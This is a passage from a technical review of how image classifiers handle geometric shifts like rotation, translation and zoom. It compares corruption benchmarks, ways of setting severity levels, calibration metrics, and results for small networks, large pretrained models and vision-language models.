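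They then built sets of 18 corruptions, three from each group, and measured how well the accuracy loss on these sets correlated with the loss on five collected datasets. The table compares the average correlations with those of two older benchmarks: ImageNet-C, which has corruptions such as noise, blur and weather, and ImageNet-P, whose sequences of small changes include rotation, translation and zoom.

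| Collected dataset | Balanced sets | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-P |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A (photographs a ResNet-50 got wrong) | 0.729 | 0.642 | 0.561 |
| ImageNet-R (artistic renditions) | 0.707 | 0.565 | 0.437 |
| ImageNetV2 (repeat of the original collection) | 0.785 | 0.857 | 0.920 |
| ObjectNet (unusual rotations and viewpoints) | 0.796 | 0.807 | 0.823 |
| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 0.725 | 0.641 | 0.511 |
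| Mean | 0.748 | 0.702 | 0.650 |

The balanced sets have the highest correlations on average, mainly because of the drawings, the artworks and ImageNet-A. ImageNet-P does best on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, which would fit the idea that small movements resemble what happens in real photographs. But these correlations are far higher than the 0.24 that Taori and colleagues found for corruptions on ImageNetV2, probably in large part because the two studies measured robustness differently. Laugros and colleagues used the plain loss of accuracy, so a model that is better overall can look more robust on both sides of the comparison. Taori and colleagues used effective robustness, which subtracts that advantage.

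A more recent and more optimistic result has the same problem. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader et al., 2025) compared models that label every pixel of a street scene. Their scores on synthetic corruptions had a correlation of 0.759 with their scores on photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. The correlation uses raw scores, and the 15 corruptions included no rotation, translation or plain zoom.

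Their results for single corruptions are more surprising. Computed snow looks different from real snow, yet scores on the two matched closely (0.867). Scores on computed fog predicted scores on real fog poorly (0.349), and computed frost was a better predictor of real frost (0.680). If this is right, how realistic a computed change looks doesn't determine how well it stands in for a real one. That weakens the case for rotation and translation as far as it depends on how natural they look.

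Researchers can now also generate realistic test images. In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to add weather and style changes in gradual steps, then tested more than 40 classifiers. The ranking of the classifiers depended on the type and strength of the change. Dünkel and colleagues argue that simple computed corruptions often miss what happens in the real world, though they acknowledge that such corruptions are easy to scale up and to vary smoothly.

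An image generator sometimes produces a picture that no longer shows the intended object, which makes its label wrong. One filter caught 88% of such pictures but also removed 12% of the good ones. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees doesn't change what it shows, so no filter is needed.

Hölzl and colleagues come closest to testing geometry directly. They trained a network that is equivariant to quarter-turns and an ordinary network of the same general design, both from scratch, then tested them on data collected from a different source. The equivariant network led by 15.3 percentage points when both were trained on pet photographs and tested on a separate set of dog images, by 2.3 on new tissue slides and by 1.5 on new photographs of scenes.

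They read this as a sign that the gains are real, which seems fair. But the network already led by 15.2, 1.8 and 2.7 points on the original test sets, so most of its advantage existed before the data changed. By Taori and colleagues' standard, this is mainly better accuracy, with little sign of extra robustness. When both networks were pretrained on ImageNet, the equivariant one fell behind on the ordinary tests by an average of 2.8 points.

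## How severity levels are chosen

The result of a rotation test depends heavily on how far the images are rotated. Researchers have set the strength of such changes by picking a few round numbers, judging what still looks like the original, adjusting it until a model fails, or measuring how much the data change.

### Three tiers and an affected fraction

Rabanser and colleagues gave their image shift three tiers, called small, medium and large. Each tier set a rotation, a translation along both axes and a zoom. They applied each tier to 10%, 50% or 100% of the test images, a share they called the affected fraction δ, which made nine versions of the shift for each dataset. They gave no reason for choosing these numbers.

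The table converts the tiers to pixels. Translations are given as percentages of the image width, which is 28 pixels on MNIST and 32 on CIFAR-10. For rotation and zoom, the table gives how far the midpoint of an image edge moves.

| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 10° | 40° | 90° |
| Translation | 5% | 20% | 40% |
| Zoom-in | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Translation, MNIST (pixels) | 1.4 | 5.6 | 11.2 |
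| Translation, CIFAR-10 (pixels) | 1.6 | 6.4 | 12.8 |
| Edge movement from rotation, MNIST (pixels) | 2.4 | 9.6 | 19.8 |
| Edge movement from rotation, CIFAR-10 (pixels) | 2.8 | 10.9 | 22.6 |
| Edge movement from zoom, MNIST (pixels) | 1.4 | 2.8 | 5.6 |
| Edge movement from zoom, CIFAR-10 (pixels) | 1.6 | 3.2 | 6.4 |

The small translation fits inside the four-pixel margin around a centred MNIST digit, but the medium and large ones don't. Zoom also reduces the margin. Enlarging a 20-pixel digit by 10% leaves 3 pixels on each side, by 20% leaves 2, and by 40% leaves none. With zoom and translation both at their full large settings, a digit fills the height of the frame and then moves by 11.2 pixels, so it loses 40% of its height.

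Photographs fill their frames, so on CIFAR-10 every tier loses something. If the program enlarges a photograph by a factor s and then moves it along both axes by a fraction t of the width, the share of the original area still in view is

((1 − t) / s)²

At the full settings, 75% of the image area remains in the small tier, 44% in the medium and 18% in the large, before subtracting what the rotation cuts off. At 18%, a photograph of a ship may show only water.

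Most images would be milder than this if the numbers are upper limits for random draws, as they are in Keras's image generator. Rabanser and colleagues mention "random rotations" but don't say whether 10, 40 and 90 are limits. If they are, and the draws are uniform, the average rotation in the large tier is 45°, and 44% of its images are rotated by no more than the medium tier's limit of 40°. But only about 6% of large-tier images would stay within all the medium limits at once (0.44 for rotation, times 0.5 for each of the two directions of translation, times 0.5 for zoom).

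Another problem is that rotation, translation and zoom all increase together from tier to tier. If a classifier does badly on the medium tier, the cause could be the 40° rotation, the 20% translation, the zoom or some mixture, and the experiment has no condition that separates them. Testing every combination of three rotations, three translations and three zooms would take 27 conditions, and the tiers cover three of those. Engstrom and colleagues avoided this problem by testing rotations and translations separately as well as together.

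The affected fraction works differently from the tiers, because it changes how many images the shift touches and leaves the transformation itself alone. If a classifier's accuracy is a₀ on untouched images and a₁ on transformed ones, its accuracy on the mixture is

(1 − δ) a₀ + δ a₁

The simple network that Mu and Gilmer tested was about 99% accurate on ordinary MNIST digits and 56% accurate on translated ones. If a fraction δ of the test images were translated, its accuracy would be 94.7% at δ = 10%, 77.5% at 50% and 56% at 100%. A milder change to every image could cause the same 4.3-point fall as translating a tenth of them. Readers can't tell these cases apart from the overall fall alone, so a report of the tier should always give δ as well.

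The published list of transformations may also be incomplete. Wijaya, Kazhdan and colleagues (2021) say that the set-up in *Failing Conceptually*, their follow-up on explaining detected shifts, closely follows that of Rabanser and colleagues. Their image shifts include shear and flips as well as translation, rotation and zoom, and the intensity level controls the amount of everything except the flips. However, they used two datasets of computer-drawn shapes, so the earlier experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 may not have included shear or flips.

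Anyone repeating those experiments should check the code that Rabanser and colleagues released against their paper. Flips would matter a good deal on MNIST because a mirrored 2 looks rather like a 5, whereas a mirrored photograph of a truck still looks ordinary.

### Limits based on how images look

Engstrom and colleagues limited rotation to 30° and translation to about 10% of the image size so that the transformed images would still look similar to the originals. They point out that visual similarity has no precise definition, since a definition would have to capture human perception in a formula. The translation limit is 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 pixels on ImageNet photographs 299 pixels wide, or between 8% and 11% of the width.

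Within these limits they tried 31 angles, spaced 2° apart, and five translations along each axis, which gives 31 × 5 × 5 = 775 versions of each image. One training method used a wider range than testing did, with rotations up to 40° and translations up to 13%.

Engstrom and colleagues count a transformed image as similar to the original if it is rotated by at most 30° and shifted by at most 3 pixels. These limits fall between Rabanser and colleagues' small and medium tiers. If the medium tier draws its values uniformly up to its own limits, only about 22% of its MNIST images and 16% of its CIFAR-10 images meet both of Engstrom and colleagues' limits.

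Mu and Gilmer tuned each corruption in MNIST-C to a single level, strong enough to lower networks' accuracy but weak enough to leave the digit readable. Their paper describes rotation, translation, scaling and shear as affine transformations without giving angles or distances, so a reader who wants the numbers needs their released code.

This way of tuning doesn't make the corruptions equally hard. The simple network was 97.7% accurate on sheared digits, 96.0% on scaled ones and 93.7% on rotated ones, but only 56.3% on translated ones. One likely reason is that a digit can move several pixels and still be readable, which leaves a wide range of strengths where networks fail and people don't. Shear distorts the digit's shape, so it probably has to be kept weaker for the digit to stay readable.

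### Five levels and sequences of small steps

The best-known scale comes from Hendrycks and Dietterich, who gave each of their 15 corruptions five severity levels, making 75 test conditions. Some corruptions also vary at random within a level, so that each image gets its own fog cloud, for example. CIFAR-10-C is the edition made from CIFAR-10 images, and it has the same four groups of corruptions:

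- Noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise.
- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom blur.
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness.
- Digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression.

As in ImageNet-C, none of the main corruptions in CIFAR-10-C is a rotation, a translation or a plain zoom, and the same is true of the four extra corruptions, which are speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation. The closest is elastic distortion, which stretches or contracts small regions of the image. A model's score on CIFAR-10-C is therefore not direct evidence of how it handles rotated images.

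Each corruption's levels run from weak to strong, but the same level can do more damage with one corruption than with another. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for steering the internal representations of image models, includes a test of CLIP, a model trained on images with captions. Gaussian noise clearly lowered CLIP's accuracy from level 3 onwards, and shot noise only from level 4. The benchmark leaves out level 5 because the damage there often hides the object. The top level therefore risks destroying the label in other tests too, not only with rotated digits.

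Levels don't carry over well between image sizes either. Hendrycks and Dietterich warned in an early version of *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018) that results on corrupted 32 × 32 images don't predict robustness on larger ones. This is a reason to be cautious about applying CIFAR-10 results to full-size photographs, and it probably applies to geometric changes too. A 3-pixel shift is about 9% of a CIFAR-10 image's width but only 1% of a 299-pixel photograph's.

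Hendrycks and Dietterich's separate sequences of small changes, which do include rotation and translation, also come in a CIFAR-10 edition. Ten kinds of change, among them scaling and tilt (a slight rotation in three dimensions), each produce a sequence of more than 30 frames. In the geometric sequences every frame is a slightly altered copy of the one before. Instead of accuracy, the main measure is the flip probability, the chance that the model's answer changes from one frame to the next:

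FP = (1 / (m(n − 1))) · Σ_i Σ_j 1[f(x_j⁽ⁱ⁾) ≠ f(x_{j−1}⁽ⁱ⁾)]

Here m is the number of sequences, n is the number of frames in each, x_j⁽ⁱ⁾ is frame j of sequence i, and the bracket equals 1 when the two answers differ and 0 when they agree. The sum over j starts at the second frame.

A sequence removes the need to decide which angle counts as "medium", though someone still has to choose the step size. Unlike accuracy, the flip probability measures only how often the prediction changes between frames, so a model that calls a truck a ship in every frame has a flip probability of zero.

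Researchers can also measure accuracy at many strengths and plot the curve, as Ovadia, Nado and colleagues did with rotated and translated MNIST digits. Readers can then see where accuracy starts to fall and pick the strength that matters to them. However, the number of tests multiplies when several parameters vary together. Ten values each for rotation, horizontal translation, vertical translation and zoom make 10,000 combinations, and with 10,000 test images that is 100 million predictions per model.

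### Levels chosen from results or from the data

Arnal, Hensel and colleagues (*MAGDiff*, 2024) studied how to detect a shift from a small batch of images. They used a random combination of rotation, translation, zoom and shear at six intensities, numbered I to VI, and applied it to 25%, 50% or 100% of the images. They chose the intensities separately for each dataset so that both detection methods they compared would almost always miss the weakest shifts and easily catch the strongest. The exact angles and distances are in their code, not in the paper.

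This choice makes sense for comparing two detectors, since a shift that both always catch, or both always miss, doesn't help tell which is better. But the numerals have no fixed meaning. With 100 images, half of them transformed, the older detector caught level VI in 83% of trials on MNIST and in 9.5% on CIFAR-10. Using such levels as evidence of how detectable rotation is in general would also be circular, because Arnal and colleagues chose them for their detectability.

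Lin, Jang and colleagues (2023), in *DC4L*, used a measurement instead. They built a system that repairs shifted images before a classifier sees them, and trained it on corruptions of their own with five levels each. For each set of images they computed the average brightness, the standard deviation and the entropy, a measure of how varied the values are. They then set level 5 so that the relevant statistic F changed by between 30% and 100%:

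0.3 ≤ |F(corrupted) − F(original)| / F(original) ≤ 1.0

Levels 1 to 4 are chosen to spread the statistic out. For uniform noise, for example, the five levels add random values of up to ±0.14, ±0.22, ±0.32, ±0.40 and ±0.90, so the noise more than doubles from level 4 to level 5. Under this rule, level 5 of one corruption could change its statistic three times as much as level 5 of another.

None of their corruptions is geometric, and the rule would work badly for geometric ones. Moving a digit within a black frame only changes where its pixels are, so the average brightness stays the same and the other two statistics should hardly change. A digit could move right up to the edge of the frame without the statistics coming near the 30% threshold.

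Ji, Alaa and Sontag (2024), in *Seq-to-Final*, required that a model could still learn the task on the shifted images. They studied how to train a model when the data keep changing, using CIFAR-10 images rotated by a further 30° at each step. Large corruptions made the images impossible to classify even for a model trained on many of them, so they could not be used to test training methods. They therefore kept their noise very weak, adding a whole number between −3 and +2 to each pixel value.

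Researchers can check whether transformed images keep enough information to be classified by training on them and seeing whether accuracy recovers. Mu and Gilmer further trained their network on each MNIST-C corruption separately. Its accuracy on the corruption it was trained on averaged 99.15%, and was 99.07% for translated digits. The corrupted images therefore still contained enough information to identify nearly every digit.

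Requiring that transformed images be learnable is a weaker condition than requiring that people can read them. Rotating every MNIST image by exactly 180° only reorders the pixels, so a network without convolutional filters could learn the rotated images as well as the originals, but a person would read the sixes as nines. The learnability condition is most useful when the transformations are random, because an upside-down 6 and an upright 9 can then appear in the same test set with different labels.

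### Comparing levels of different changes

Rabanser and colleagues also used small, medium and large Gaussian noise, with standard deviations of 1, 10 and 100. From the small tier to the large one, the noise grows a hundredfold, the rotation ninefold, the translation eightfold and the zoom fourfold. "Medium" noise is therefore not necessarily as strong as a "medium" image shift.

Noise and image shifts with similar severity labels can differ widely in pixel distance. If the standard deviations refer to the usual 0–255 scale, small, medium and large noise on MNIST have typical ℓ2 distances of about 0.11, 1.1 and 11, with pixel values rescaled to 0–1 and before any clipping. Moving a one-pixel-wide stroke sideways by one pixel gives a distance of 6.3, nearly six times that of medium noise. Rabanser and colleagues also found the small image shift easier to detect than medium noise. With 10,000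 test images, their best method detected the shift in 93% of cases and the noise in only 37%.

Averages over a severity level have the same problem. When Rabanser and colleagues compared results by intensity, they counted the removal of images from one class as a small shift, adversarial examples as a medium shift, and two combinations that include a medium image shift as large shifts. An average labelled "medium" therefore depends on which kinds of shift are in the group, and adding or removing one could change it considerably.

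Hendrycks and Dietterich dealt with unequal difficulty by dividing by the errors of a reference model. They add up a model's error rates over the five levels of a corruption and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an early convolutional network:

CE = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (the same sum for AlexNet)

On their ImageNet benchmark, a ResNet-50 made 57% as many errors as AlexNet on brightened images and 89% as many on images with glass blur, which imitates frosted glass. Measuring errors relative to AlexNet's gives a fairer average over corruptions than raw error rates do, but the scores then depend on AlexNet's particular weaknesses. If AlexNet is unusually bad at one corruption, other models look good at it.

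Ji and colleagues measure severity from the images alone, without using a classifier. They reduce each image to at most 100 numbers and compute the Wasserstein-2 distance between two sets of images, which is based on the least total movement needed to turn one set into the other. They divide this by the distance between the training and test images of the sequence's final step, which have gone through the same changes, so a value of 1 means no more difference than chance would produce. A single 30° rotation of CIFAR-10 scored 1.65. Adding their weak noise to the rotation made no measurable difference. Three rounds of red tinting, each adding 30 to the red values, scored 1.54.

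This distance doesn't rise steadily with the angle. Ji and colleagues rotated images by a further 30° at each step, some classes clockwise and others anticlockwise, and measured the distance from each step to the final one at 90°. Unrotated images scored 1.12, while images turned by 30° scored 1.55 and images turned by 60° scored 1.53. The researchers attribute this to the black corners, which appear at 30° and 60° but not at 0° or 90°. To a person, the photograph turned by 90° is plainly the furthest from the original. A severity scale built on this distance would rank a quarter-turn as milder than a 30° tilt, because the distance reflects the black corners as much as the rotation.

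### Setting levels by human recognition

Basing severity levels on human accuracy could solve much of the comparability problem. Researchers would show people images at many strengths and set the top level at the strength where their accuracy falls to, say, 95%. The top level would then correspond to the same human accuracy for rotation, noise and fog. Researchers could also see how much of a classifier's error comes from images that nobody could label.

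Mu and Gilmer's visual inspection is a rough version of this that doesn't measure how often people succeed. Hendrycks and Dietterich mention two studies that compared people with networks. Dodge and Karam found that people cope better than networks with Gaussian noise and blur, even when the networks have trained on those distortions. Geirhos and colleagues tested people and networks on noisy and elastically distorted images and found that they make different mistakes. These studies compare performance at a given strength, but the same kind of measurement could be used to choose the strength.

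The large tier's rotation probably destroys few labels for a reader who knows that no digit has turned by more than 90°. Sixes and nines make up about a fifth of MNIST, and the rotation would leave about one in nine of them close to a quarter-turn, where the reader would have to guess. By a rough calculation, guessing wrong half the time would lower accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points over the whole test set. The translation and zoom, which can remove 40% of a digit's height, probably destroy more.

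Human results depend on how the experiment is run, since people may do better with more time or after some practice with rotated digits. CIFAR-10 photographs are tiny, and some are hard to name even when unaltered, so researchers would also need to measure h at zero strength.

What people can recognise also doesn't show how often each strength occurs. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as average accuracy over corruptions drawn according to their real-world frequency, yet their benchmark gives its five levels equal weight. A better weighting for tilted photographs would require a record of how far the pictures sent to a particular system tilt. A 40° rotation might never occur in a system that reads scanned forms but could occur every day in an app for phone photographs.

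## Accuracy and confidence under random transformations

Researchers mostly report average-case accuracy, a classifier's accuracy when each test image gets one transformation chosen without regard to the classifier. Some also check the classifier's confidence, because misreading a tilted digit does less harm at 40% confidence than at 99%.

### Six models on MNIST-C

Mu and Gilmer tested six models on their 15 corruptions, each set to a single strength. Four were convolutional networks, one plain and three with adversarial training. Two of those three were trained against projected gradient descent (PGD), which builds an adversarial example in many small steps, and the other against alterations made by a second neural network (GAN in the table). The fifth model, a capsule network, arranges its units in groups that can record an object's pose as well as its presence. The sixth, ABS (analysis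 by synthesis), learns to generate digits and picks the class whose generated digit best matches the input.

The table gives rounded accuracies in per cent for the four geometric corruptions and a few others. The mean covers all 15 corruptions and the uncorrupted digits.

| | Plain | PGD, design 1 | PGD, design 2 | GAN, design 2 | Capsule | ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary digits | 99.2 | 98.4 | 98.5 | 98.9 | 99.4 | 99.0 |
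| Translate | 56.3 | 53.8 | 60.4 | 58.9 | 63.7 | 50.2 |
| Rotate | 93.7 | 91.5 | 91.5 | 92.5 | 93.5 | 91.7 |
| Scale | 96.0 | 85.9 | 91.9 | 92.3 | 96.3 | 86.2 |
| Shear | 97.7 | 97.0 | 97.4 | 97.4 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Brightness | 97.3 | 44.6 | 10.4 | 31.0 | 19.7 | 98.1 |
| Fog | 91.7 | 65.2 | 50.1 | 62.3 | 16.3 | 52.1 |
| Impulse noise | 95.2 | 57.5 | 55.7 | 50.3 | 85.5 | 97.1 |
| Shot noise | 98.3 | 98.1 | 98.2 | 98.4 | 98.3 | 97.3 |
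| Mean | 91.2 | 80.1 | 78.9 | 81.1 | 77.6 | 82.5 |

The plain network's error rate roughly doubled under shot noise, tripled under shear, and rose fivefold under scaling, eightfold under rotation and 56-fold under translation. Its second-lowest accuracy, after translation, was 67.17% on the corruption that keeps only the digit's outlines. It was at least 91% accurate on the other 13 corruptions, so its average of 91.21% combines high accuracy on most corruptions with very low accuracy on two.

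Translation was also hard for the other five models, which scored between 50% and 64%. The capsule network did best, which fits its design, but still misclassified more than a third of the translated digits.

Adversarial training lowered mean accuracy by 10 to 12 points, but geometric transformations caused little of the drop. Shear, scaling, rotation and translation together account for 9% of the accuracy that the first PGD network lost relative to the plain one, and for 1% to 2% of what the other two lost. Brightness, impulse noise and fog account for between two thirds and seven eighths. This fits Mu and Gilmer's thresholding explanation, since the network would treat a strongly brightened background as ink and could no longer distinguish the digit. One of the networks scored 10.36% on brightened digits, about the same as guessing. On translated digits, two of the three adversarially trained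 networks did slightly better than the plain one, so training against pixel changes had little effect on robustness to movement.

Mu and Gilmer also report a relative corruption error, which compares how much a model f loses on corruption c with how much the plain network b loses:

relative CE = (E_c(f) − E_clean(f)) / (E_c(b) − E_clean(b))

E is an error rate, and the score is the average over the corruptions, in per cent. The plain network scores 100 by definition and the capsule network 531. More than half of that 531 comes from brightness, because the formula divides by the plain network's loss, which was only 1.9 points on brightened digits. The four geometric corruptions contribute about 4% of it. The capsule network was the best of the six on translated digits, yet it ranks second worst on this score. The separate rows are therefore a better guide to rotation and translation than the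 summary.

### What retraining does to the test

Further training on a single corruption brings the plain network back to about 99% on that corruption. Mu and Gilmer tested whether such training also helps with unseen corruptions by leaving out each of their 31 candidate corruptions in turn, training the network on the other 30 and testing it on the one left out. Average accuracy on the left-out corruption rose only from 90.4% to 91.7%. Training on all 31 raised the average to 98.0%.

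The geometric corruptions don't follow the average:

| Test digits | Ordinary training | All corruptions but this one | All 31 | Only this one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate | 56.3 | 87.4 | 96.9 | 99.1 |
| Rotate | 93.7 | 94.3 | 97.4 | 99.1 |
| Scale | 96.0 | 85.4 | 97.5 | 99.4 |
| Shear | 97.7 | 96.9 | 98.2 | 99.3 |

Accuracy on translated digits rose by 31 points, although the training set contained none. Training on the 30 other corruptions, which included rotation, scaling, shear and an elastic distortion that moves small patches, may have taught the network to tolerate ink in unusual places. But accuracy on scaled digits fell by more than 10 points, even though their training set included much the same related corruptions. Without translation, accuracy on the other 14 corruptions in the final benchmark fell by 0.6 points on average. Training on many kinds of corruption therefore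 gave almost no general protection, and the large gain on translation makes the overall average misleading.

Mu and Gilmer conclude that a benchmark of this kind loses its meaning once models train on its corruptions. A network may score 99% on rotated digits because it can handle changes absent from its training data, or only because that data included rotated images.

Accuracy under a geometric shift is hard to interpret without a list of the augmentations used in training. The usual training recipe for CIFAR-10 adds a four-pixel border to each photograph and cuts out a random 32 × 32 window, which moves the photograph by up to four pixels in each direction. A network trained this way has already been trained on shifts as large as those in a three-pixel translation test, while the same test would be new to a network trained on centred MNIST digits.

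### Confidence on rotated and shifted digits

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the test images into groups by confidence and averages the mismatch:

ECE = Σ_s (n_s / N) · |acc_s − conf_s|

Here n_s is the number of images in group s, N is the total, and acc_s and conf_s are the group's accuracy and average confidence. If a rotation cuts a network's accuracy to 60% while its average confidence stays at 95%, the ECE is at least 0.35.

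ECE has a loophole. A classifier that gives every digit a 10% chance of being each class is almost perfectly calibrated on MNIST and useless. The Brier score closes the loophole by comparing the whole list of probabilities with the correct answer:

Brier = Σ_y (p_y − t_y)²

where t_y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. (Some versions also divide by the number of classes.) Suppose a network gives a digit 91% for 7, 4.5% for 1 and 0.6% for each of the rest. Its Brier score is 0.01 if the digit is a 7 and 1.73 if it is a 1. The useless classifier always scores 0.9.

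Ovadia and colleagues trained LeNet on ordinary MNIST digits and tested it on digits that they rotated, or moved sideways, by increasing amounts. Their translations were cyclic, so ink that left one side of the frame came back on the other. That way no ink is lost, although a large move can split a digit in two. They compared the untreated network with several ways of getting more honest probabilities:

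- Temperature scaling divides the ten scores by one constant before softmax. Researchers fit the constant on held-out ordinary images.
- Dropout switches off random units at test time and averages the results of many passes.
- An ensemble averages ten networks trained from different random starting points.
- Stochastic variational inference (SVI) learns a range of plausible values for each weight, then averages predictions over many random draws from those ranges.
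- Two cheaper versions apply dropout or SVI to the last layer only.

Accuracy fell similarly for every method as the digits were rotated or moved further, but the Brier scores differed much more. Temperature scaling was well calibrated on ordinary test digits, but once the shift was large it did worse than nearly every method except the untreated network. This is not very surprising, since its constant is chosen using upright, centred digits. In the example above, a constant of 2 would lower the confidence in 7 from 91% to 53%, but the same constant applies to every image, however far it has turned.

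SVI was the least accurate method on ordinary digits but had by far the best Brier score on strongly shifted ones. Its confidence was lower overall, and its high-confidence predictions were correct more often than those of the other methods. Some of this advantage may come from the lower confidence itself, which hurts slightly on easy digits and helps when accuracy collapses.

A six rotated by a large angle can look like a nine, so the Brier score counts some answers as confident mistakes even though most people would give the same answers. No method for estimating uncertainty could avoid this without also becoming less confident about upright nines.

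The methods rank differently on photographs than on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, Ovadia and colleagues used Hendrycks and Dietterich's corruptions instead of rotation and translation, and ensembles did best overall. The median ECE across the corrupted sets was 0.127 for the untreated network, 0.049 with temperature scaling, 0.037 for ensembles and 0.034 with dropout. On the more damaging corruptions, ensembles had the lowest ECE, with an upper quartile of 0.110 against 0.174 for dropout, 0.180 for temperature scaling and 0.288 for the untreated network. Ensembles also did best on ImageNet, and SVI was hard to get working on larger datasets.

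The study tested confidence under rotation and translation only on the dataset where the methods ranked differently than on the others. An ensemble of about five networks is probably the safer choice for photographs, but that is a guess based on results for other kinds of image damage.

### Recent results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

In *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring*, Lindner, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tested small residual networks on MNIST digits that were randomly rotated by any angle, randomly sheared, and scaled by factors from 0.56 to 1.8. A network trained on digits transformed in the same way was 99.2% accurate on ordinary digits and 98.7% accurate on transformed ones.

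This agrees with Mu and Gilmer's retraining result. It also shows that most sixes and nines can still be told apart after rotation. If none could, a network would have to guess on about a fifth of MNIST and could reach only about 90%, but the score was 98.7%. The network presumably relies on small habits of handwriting, such as how the tail curves. A person might not notice these, so a trained network can sometimes identify a digit that a human reader can't.

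Networks trained only on upright digits still lose accuracy on rotated ones. Rahman, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Tunable Soft Equivariance with Guarantees*, trained small networks without convolution on standard MNIST and tested them on digits turned by up to 60° either way. In a comparison with an earlier method, their design, which builds in some tolerance of rotation, scored about 85%, measured as the geometric mean of its accuracies on upright and rotated digits. If its accuracy on upright digits was 98%, its accuracy on rotated ones was about 74%.

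For CIFAR-10, Rahman and colleagues used much larger models that had already been trained on other photographs: ViT-B/16, DINOv2 and ResNet-50. The first two are vision transformers, which cut a picture into squares and learn how the squares relate, and ResNet-50 is a convolutional network. DINOv2 was trained on a very large collection of unlabelled photographs. Rahman and colleagues enlarged the CIFAR photographs to each model's input size, replaced the model's final layer and trained the model further. At test time they rotated each photograph by a random angle of up to 30° in either direction.

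| Accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10, upright | CIFAR-10, rotated | CIFAR-100, upright | CIFAR-100, rotated | ImageNet, upright | ImageNet, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 97.79 | 96.62 | 86.36 | 84.09 | 81.67 | 77.29 |
| DINOv2 | 98.81 | 97.27 | 91.01 | 85.52 | 84.27 | 82.82 |
| ResNet-50 | 96.32 | 91.15 | 83.10 | 73.73 | 77.91 | 75.12 |

Engstrom and colleagues' standard CIFAR-10 network of 2017 reached 60.9% accuracy under random rotation and translation. The newer test omits translation, so the results aren't directly comparable, but its loss of one to five points is clearly smaller. Rotation still more than doubled the error rates of DINOv2 and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, and ResNet-50 lost more than nine points on CIFAR-100.

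Rotation changed the models' probabilities as well as their answers. Rahman and colleagues measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a model's outputs for the original and the rotated photograph, which is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. On CIFAR-10 it averaged 0.07 for ViT-B/16, 0.08 for DINOv2 and 0.27 for ResNet-50. DINOv2 was the most accurate of the three on rotated photographs, but its probabilities changed slightly more than those of ViT-B/16.

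Small gaps in the table may not be reliable. When Rahman and colleagues repeated the training with five random seeds, ResNet-50's geometric mean on CIFAR-10 averaged 94.9%, compared with 93.7% for the run in the table.

On ImageNet, accuracy fell without a sudden collapse as the range of rotation angles widened. ViT-B/16 fell from 79.0% with rotations of up to 15° to 72.7% with rotations of up to 60°, ResNet-50 from 75.8% to 70.7%, and DINOv2 from 83.6% to 80.4%. Each figure is an average over a range that includes small angles, so accuracy at exactly 60° is probably lower than the average for rotations of up to 60°.

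These CIFAR-10 results cover rotation only. *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (2025) also rotated CIFAR-10 images by random multiples of 45° to compare methods that straighten an image before classifying it. There seem to be no recent CIFAR-10 figures for large pretrained models under translation or zoom.

### Large models on other photographs

Classifiers do much worse when only the object is rotated and pasted onto a new background than when the whole photograph is rotated. SI-Score is a test set of ImageNet objects that were cut out, rotated and pasted onto other backgrounds. Lindner and colleagues report 38.8% accuracy for a ViT-B/16 and 48.0% for a ResNet-50 on its rotated objects, with no correction applied. Some of the difficulty must come from the new backgrounds, so these scores don't measure the effect of rotation alone.

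Robustness also depends on the task. *What DINO saw* (2026) tested DINOv2's features on labelling the regions of a photograph. The overlap between predicted and correct regions, where 1 is perfect, was 0.762 on untouched photographs, 0.760 after a cyclic shift and 0.456 after a quarter-turn. The simple classifier on top of the features had learned from upright photographs, and the test turned the features back before applying it, so the drop means that the features themselves had changed. DINOv2's small losses in Rahman and colleagues' test were for whole-image labels and tilts of up to 30°, so they may not hold for other tasks or larger angles.

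Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, tested 18 variants of CLIP and the similar model SigLIP, which can classify images without further training. They used an image generator to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes in front of 20 kinds of background, then changed one thing at a time. Each model chose among all 1,000 ImageNet labels. The models' average accuracy was 59.0% with only the background changed, 58.4% after translation, 51.3% after rotation and 31.1% after a change of scale.

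Rotation reduced accuracy much more for some models than for others. The most accurate model, a large one trained on five billion filtered images, fell from 65.2% to 61.7%. The weakest, the smallest of OpenAI's original CLIP models, fell from 47.9% to 30.1%. Changes of scale greatly reduced accuracy for all 18 models, and the best reached only 39.3%.

This order is almost the reverse of the one on MNIST-C, where translation was by far the most harmful geometric change and scaling was mild. The two tests use different strengths, and centred digits are unusual training data, so neither order holds for neural networks in general. Finding out which transformation is most harmful to a particular model requires testing that model at strengths that could plausibly occur in use.

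### Vision-language models

Vision-language models answer written questions about pictures. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (Qiu, Meurer and colleagues, 2026) tested six of these models from 2025: GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and four open Qwen models. Newer models have since replaced the strongest of the six.

In one task, models saw an upright picture next to a copy turned by 90°, 180° or 270° and had to name the main object from seven options. All six scored 100% on photographs and between 94.5% and 97.5% on sketches. These scores don't establish near-perfect invariance to rotation, because a model could name the object from the upright picture without recognising the turned copy.

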